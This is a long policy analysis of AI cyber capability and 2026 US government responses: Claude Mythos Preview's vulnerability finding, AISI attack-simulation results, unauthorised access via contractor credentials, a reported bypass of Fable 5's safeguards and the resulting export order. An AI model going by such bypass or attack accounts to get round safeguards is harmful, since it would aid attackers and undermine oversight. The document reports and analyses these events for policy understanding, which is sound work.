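Judge Warren dealt with one article from one publisher, but an AI model can write a new explanation for each person who asks, so officials have no manuscript to review beforehand. If an explanation contained weapons information that the government had not declassified, it would seem to count as Restricted Data from the moment the model wrote it, even if no official knew it existed. The Act's criminal penalties for disclosure depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, and a company might not intend the disclosure or have any way of knowing what its model had told one user. It is also unsettled whether weights that can generate Restricted Data are themselves Restricted Data.

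Controlling documents would still help with some of these risks. A company can remove leaked reports from its training data, and an agency can keep secrets out of training. These measures work best for facts that appear in only a few documents, such as an agent's name. They do much less to protect a conclusion that a model can derive from textbooks and published papers, as the successful predictions in Morris and colleagues' experiments show on a small scale.

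The officials who review documents one at a time face the same difficulty. The 2009 order allows them to classify a combination of unclassified facts that reveals something new, but only when the government owns or controls the information, and they must first notice the combination. The Pentagon alone has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that faster declassification could make it easier for an adversary to piece together a secret from released fragments. The system might reduce that danger if it compared each document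 with everything already released, which no human reviewer could do, but the Pentagon has not announced such a check.

A filter on the model's answers avoids some of these problems because it can block a dangerous explanation wherever the facts came from and whoever owns them. The NNSA's work with Anthropic is probably a better use of secret knowledge than another attempt to ban an article, since officials did not have to prove in public which facts were dangerous. But the filter gives users less protection against mistakes. *The Progressive* could challenge the government's claims in court, while a nuclear engineering student whose question Claude refuses can complain only to Anthropic, whose staff may not know why the NNSA put that subject on its list.

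## Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose instead of releasing it publicly. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in computer systems, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it considered strong enough for a public release. Hacking is harder to filter than questions about nuclear weapons, because attackers and defenders may ask a model to look for the same flaws. A filter for nuclear weapons questions inconveniences few customers, since few have a good reason to ask them.

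### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in *Project Glasswing* on 7 April. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The people who maintain important software could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic's page for the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, called this a "head start" for defenders.

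Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. It intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and to offer models as capable as Mythos widely once it could block their most dangerous answers. Removing the hacking skill was probably not an option, since Anthropic attributes that skill to the model's general ability to write and reason about code, which is much of what customers pay for.

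In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws on its own to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in all three before Anthropic described them.

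Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how long it searches and in which programs, so the two totals are only a rough guide to the improvement.

### What the British testers found

AISI had early access and tested the model independently. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI has run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms.

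Some of the tests were "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It stood out less on the easier "apprentice" tasks, solving more than 85% of them, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

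AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

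In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two checkpoints with the same 45% chance of success would differ by three or more about one time in four. The successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence, because the older checkpoint never completed it.

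AISI's test networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually skilled, but they cannot confirm the company's count of flaws in real software because AISI used systems it had built itself.

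### Who had access

Anthropic's announcement named 12 participants: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Axios' *Scoop* put the total at around 40, a little below Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic chose mainly organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update benefits, so giving access to a few dozen software makers can protect far more people than giving it to a few dozen hospitals. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but the announcement didn't describe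 a way for ordinary companies to do so.

The programme then grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos*, or to roughly 200 in 15 countries by late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The totals would agree if the 150 excluded the original 50 or so, but neither outlet explains its count.

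The evidence that the NSA used the model comes mostly from anonymous sources. Two told Axios that the agency had it, and one of them said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. This was awkward for the department, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply.

Axios could not find out how the NSA was using the model, though it found that other organisations mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relays a Bloomberg report that the agency had tried the model on Microsoft software and was impressed by its speed. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say what the agency had found or whether it already knew of the flaws. It was also unclear whether any agency had used Mythos Preview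 in offensive operations. The Microsoft tests don't show this either way, because the NSA could report a flaw to Microsoft or exploit it abroad. The equities process that governs this choice should apply to flaws the agency finds with a purchased model, but its decisions are secret.

British access is better documented. AISI published its results, and the NSA's British counterparts have said they could use the model through AISI. Other allied governments spent months arranging access for their agencies, banks and large companies, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026).

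Most other people had no access. JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named in April. Smaller banks, most hospitals and independent researchers had to rely on public models, which were weaker and had safeguards that could interfere with security work. The Slop, a little-known news site, reported in April that CISA still did not have access either. If that is correct, the model was available to a US agency that both breaks into foreign systems and defends the government's own, but not to the agency whose main job is to help hospitals and utilities defend theirs.

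### Senator Warner's account of the classified tests

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that companies should have to test powerful models before releasing them.

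Warner's account was second-hand. The Economist quoted him, and social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reported that government testers had used the model to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and that no outsider had broken in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that it would be a mistake to read Warner's words literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats. Joshi had not seen the tests either, so his correction is an informed guess.

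On 23 June, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which appeared in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The official said the model had found some flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

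An intruder who finds a flaw in a program still has to write a working exploit, and may then discover that the program gives no access to anything important. The testers also presumably began with access to the networks, whereas a foreign hacker would first need a way into a system that has no internet connection.

Still, the official's version is plausible and would be serious. Classified networks are slow to receive updates, and IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) notes that AI can speed up the search for bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. The firm's experts recommend dividing networks into isolated parts and improving detection, so that one flaw does not expose everything. These measures would help whichever account was closer to the truth. However, Warner's remark was limited as evidence for a new law because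 his colleagues could not find out how many systems the testers had tried, what access they had started with or how far the model had got.

### Users without permission

Unapproved users may have gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Citing Bloomberg, The Slop reported that members of an online chat group interested in unreleased models had guessed its online location from the format Anthropic used for other models, logged in with a contractor's credentials, and used it regularly since. The group claimed to be curious rather than malicious.

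Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its own systems. It did not confirm the group's account in that statement. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, also traces the access to a contractor, but it probably draws on the same press reports.

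Even if all the group's claims were true, they had used the model without obtaining its weights. Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the credentials, whereas the NSA could not take back EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it. But the incident shows that adding partners increases risk, because each new organisation brings employees and contractors who can lose a password, and Anthropic can't supervise them all.

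### How long the exclusivity lasted

Partners lost their advantage in stages, because rival models improved and Anthropic itself began selling a similar one.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | AISI reports that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, is far above its earlier trend | 36 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public | 63 |
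| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its cyber functions | 149 |
| 6 October | Anthropic lets security teams apply for three levels of cyber access | 182 |

AISI's May results showed that OpenAI could also build such a model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the trend AISI had estimated in February. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up for good or jumped once. GPT-5.5 still did worse than the newer Mythos checkpoint on the simulated networks. For people without access to Mythos, a rival model narrows the gap only if they can get it and its safeguards allow the work they want to do.

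The 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 are the best estimate of the public's access lag, but that estimate could be too high or too low. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was longer. If time horizons double every four months, a 63-day lead corresponds to a time horizon about 1.4 times as long, but the real advantage was probably greater because Mythos Preview was far above the trend. Fable 5 also lacked some of the abilities that made Mythos valuable to hackers and defenders, and the public had it for only three days before Anthropic withdrew it to comply with a government order.

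The public still did not have access to the full cyber capabilities in September. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI restricted certain uses of a model that many people could buy, while Anthropic in April had restricted the whole of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since moved towards restricting uses as well. Under the programme it expanded in October, security professionals who qualify can use its best models with fewer blocked requests, and existing Glasswing members move into one of the programme's three levels.

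Open-weight models may close the remaining gap without any company's permission. If the four-to-seven-month lags AISI measured in mid-2026 applied to Mythos Preview, a model of similar skill would first become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. mjtsai (2026), a technology blog, relays a report that the Chinese security company 360 announced a rival to Mythos in June, but 360 made the comparison itself.

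### Was the head start worth having?

A head start protects people only if software makers confirm each flaw, write a patch and persuade customers to install it before attackers have an equally good tool. Among the partners, Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to IBTimes UK. If the model had been released to everyone at once, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws as soon as the partners did.

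By late May, however, Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. Moussouris counted only a small share as patched, which suggests that repairs were far slower than discoveries. Finding a flaw early doesn't help if nobody repairs it before attackers get a similar model. Restricting the model for longer would have given software makers more time, but competitors were already catching up, so Anthropic alone could not have extended the head start for long. Money and staff for the people writing patches might have helped more than extra weeks. Anthropic donated $4 million but offered $100 million in use of the model, which would mostly produce more reports.

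Critics can also object that the programme protected some people much better than others. Anthropic would answer that everyone who runs Windows or Linux benefits from a patch. This is a good answer for shared software, but it doesn't help a regional bank that depends on programs written by its own staff, which no partner will examine. A patch can even increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can study it to learn what it repaired. On 4 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed the Treasury secretary to strengthen the whole financial system's defences before models like Mythos became widely available, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026).

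The partners also gained commercially. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had months to learn what their smaller competitors could not. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also partners, provided the cloud services through which participants could use the model. When the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its partners for profit, since a list of the companies with the most important software would look much the same. An independent body could have chosen the partners without raising as much suspicion, and Anthropic itself suggested that one might eventually take over such work.

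In a June letter opposing the government's restrictions, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models for security work. If they were right, companies outside the programme had lost less than they feared, and Anthropic had less reason to keep the model from them. AISI's results fit this view for simple tasks but not for long attacks, because as of April no other model had completed the attack on the simulated network.

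Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims about unpatched flaws, because publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of these flaws, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the code. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation, and a matching code proves that the company wrote that exact text before April's announcement. It does not prove that the flaw was dangerous, which other researchers can judge only after the details are public.

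Anthropic stood to gain from exaggerating the model's danger, since calling a model too dangerous to sell can make it seem very capable. But Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) lists people believing the hype as one of the two big risks for American AI companies, and AInauten argues that Anthropic's warnings invited regulators to treat its models as nearly too dangerous to release. That risk gave the company a reason not to overstate the danger. Its partners bore some of the risk too. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a 23 June *New York Times* report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos amid the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

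## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models and the open models beyond its reach

In April 2026 Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department overruled the company's decision to release two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by barring foreigners everywhere from using them without a licence. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and did not apply to open-weight models from other countries. According to Anthropic, at least one of those models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government.

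### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The *Post*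 also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that users could remove the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

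The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

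| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Any customer | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Lutnick listed the organisations readmitted on 26 June in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department withdrew the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

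### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use products. It often makes new rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, which takes months. According to Lawfare, BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for a particular item. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

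BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague has exported it to India.

Lutnick applied this idea to the use of an AI model. He required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered a British customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

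An internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a sales or coding tool can automatically send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to block everyone.

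The order's legal basis is doubtful. Fable 5 customers receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Lutnick also justified a worldwide restriction with a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Lawfare, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

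No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and claimed "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once the models were available again.

In November BIS issued a general rule on remote access that covers chips rather than models. It restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. The new rule also removed a 2025 control on model weights that the administration had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls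 In The Cloud* (2026). The government gave up this standing control five months after using an emergency letter to restrict two models, though it could still try to send another letter.

### The evidence that neither side published

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, and the government did not publish the letter. The public heard the government's case mostly from unnamed officials. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which also reported that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem, but a source close to the company denied this.

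Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so withdrawing models for every narrow bypass would stop all new releases.

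Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

The disagreement was therefore about how much the bypass made possible. If it gave access to everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have had a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If it allowed only work that cheaper models already did, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody. Outsiders could have judged this from Amazon's report, the NSA's review and Anthropic's test records, but none of the three organisations published its evidence. Withholding the technique made sense while it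 still worked, but publishing a summary of its results would have been much less risky.

Anthropic's account is more convincing because it specifies the models and results, and Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has also criticised Gold Eagle, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and the NSA may have gone further than Amazon's researchers.

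The settlement also suggests the danger was limited. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. According to the company, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, so it settled for much less. It may have cared more about Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation than about the safeguards. Before the settlement, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that a change of attitude might be enough.

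### What customers, allies and developers could learn

Customers learned very little from the order about whether Fable 5 was safe. The public evidence was a warning without details and a denial from the company that sold the model. Customers did learn that they could lose a model within hours, even if they had done nothing wrong and used it only in the United States. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which of their programs depended on the models and to prepare a substitute.

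Allied governments were in much the same position. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order made no exception for British users. The organisations Lutnick readmitted on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. Anthropic already blocked users in China, so abroad the order mainly affected people in friendly countries. It may also have stopped some foreign spies who were using accounts in other countries, but nobody has published evidence of that.

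Some companies saw a market in this uncertainty. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The system switches between publicly available models, including those of American companies. A customer could keep working if one model became unavailable, but not if the US government restricted all the best ones.

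Developers learned that they now needed the government's agreement for a model at the level of Mythos, whatever the law required. An administration official told Axios that any model that strong would have to go through the administration first. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It told the government who the partners were and described the arrangement as short-term.

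Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging safeguard bypasses. The draft scale measures how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models did the same work. A scale like this could have given the government and Anthropic specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, although they would still have needed to agree on the facts.

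The order may also have given companies a reason to keep their best models internal. Axios suggested that American developers might become wary of showing them, but it named no company that had done so. Keeping a model internal would not fully protect it from an order, since Lutnick's covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. But it would make an order less likely, because neither a rival nor the NSA can find a weakness in a model they have never used. A developer might also become more reluctant to let outsiders test its safeguards if a single report could lead to its product being taken off the market.

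### How far behind the open models are

Even a lawful and well-founded order would have had a limited effect, because Lutnick could restrict only models that an American company controlled. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of the world's strongest open models, and users don't need an American licence to download them. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the results in Amazon's report, is part of an open-weight series from the Chinese company Moonshot.

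Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. On AISI's cyber tests, two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. The seven-month gap came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which are more relevant to the government's concern because an attacker needs to do more than find one flaw. If time horizons double every four months, a lag of four to seven months means the leading closed models' horizons would be two to about three and a half times as long as those of the open models.

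On that basis, an open model comparable to Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A permanent ban on foreign use of Mythos 5 would have denied foreign users its abilities for perhaps seven months. That delay could be valuable if software makers used it to repair their products. But the June order also took the model away from the organisations using it for repairs, and made no exceptions in the first two weeks.

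The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Developers of open models may train them to do well on popular tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary work. The gap could also be smaller than estimated if the best Chinese models are private. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had very good private models.

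Supporters of export controls can also argue that the lag depends on which models foreigners are allowed to use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If distillation is one of the main reasons Chinese developers keep up, restricting access to the best American models would lengthen the lag. But nobody has measured how much distillation contributes, and a company can close suspicious accounts without cutting off every foreigner.

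### Military use of open models abroad

Foreign armies can use open models without asking the developer. The best-known early example is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers described in a 2024 paper. Reuters reported in November of that year that they had built it by adapting an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to answer military questions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

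Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could not take back the weights. The paper shows only that military researchers had experimented with Llama. They trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small dataset for the field, and did not say whether the army had put it into service.

DeepSeek's open-weight models became popular in early 2025. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the company was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that procurement records for the army and its suppliers mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the official's figures. In October 2025 Reuters published its own review of Chinese research papers, patents and tenders. It found about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and a military vehicle that the state-owned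 manufacturer Norinco had advertised as using the company's models.

These documents are evidence of different things. A paper shows that researchers tried an idea, and a patent shows that they wanted to protect it. A tender is better evidence of demand, because an army that asks for DeepSeek intends to spend money on it, but the supplier may never deliver a working system. Norinco displayed its vehicle as a product, which does not prove that soldiers use it. Reuters could not establish that all the systems it found were in operation.

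The clearest public claim that the Chinese military has actually used an open model involves medical care. The *South China Morning Post* reported in March 2025 that a Chinese army hospital had announced the deployment of a DeepSeek model to help its doctors. The public record therefore supports the claim that the Chinese military is buying and using open models, but not that one has guided a weapon in battle.

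DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so the Chinese army could probably have obtained its models even if the weights were private. ChatBIT is the better example of an American release helping a foreign military, but it is out of date as an argument for restricting American open models, because Chinese researchers can now build on strong Chinese models.

### Arguments over openness

The US military has its own reasons to want open models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a buyer who has the weights can inspect a model, run it on its own computers and hire any qualified company to maintain it. The paper compares this to buying aircraft. When choosing a new helicopter, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open designs, which let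 other companies maintain the aircraft later.

Local control is also the best protection against an order like the one in June. A hospital in Seoul that runs an open model on its own machines keeps the model even if Washington or the developer later restricts access to it. If American companies do not offer good open models, allies who want this security may choose Chinese ones. They would then depend on China for future versions, though not for the copies they already had.

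Being open to inspection is only a limited advantage. Outsiders can run any test they like on an open model and study its internal workings, which they could not do with Fable 5. But nobody can yet interpret the billions of numbers in a model well enough to be certain that it has no hidden flaw.

The main argument against releasing model weights is that a developer cannot recall them. When Anthropic learned of the bypass in Fable 5, it wrote a new filter and applied it to every customer, which it could not have done with an open-weight model. Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 does not cover open models.

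CSIS found the evidence of serious harm inconclusive, which was reasonable in 2024. Since then, Mythos Preview has found thousands of previously unknown flaws, so the case for caution is now stronger for models at that level. It is much weaker for an open model that only matches others already available for download, since withholding it would not keep the capability from anyone. The first developer able to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 will face the hardest decision. Waiting would give defenders more time, but only until another developer, perhaps in a country with different rules, published a comparable model.

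## Testing commercial models by secret standards under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order on Anthropic's models, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 sets up a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. A company can bring an unreleased model to the government, and officials measure its hacking skill with a classified benchmark. If the model reaches a threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model", and the government can ask for early access. Officials have published neither the threshold nor the rules for taking part.

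### What section 3 sets up

The federal government was already testing unreleased models before the order. In May, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before launch, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, Hadas Gold reported in CNN's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026). According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, companies also gave the centre versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. The order instead gave the main decision to an intelligence agency, with only an advisory role for CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

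The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, but policy researchers generally take it to include deciding which models reach it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing its own result.

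The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development would qualify. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

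The government's 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners", not before the public release, so the public may wait much longer than a month. If the partners then had the model for 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the public would get it 93 days after the government. With AI time horizons doubling every four months, the government's model would have a time horizon about 1.7 times as long as the public's.

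Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. That statement does not limit officials' powers under other laws, such as export controls. A later section says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the deadline, and that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

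Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Attendees could not photograph or scan the final document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, so even the companies that attended rely partly on memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

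Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from anonymous people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account, which differs from the order in several ways.

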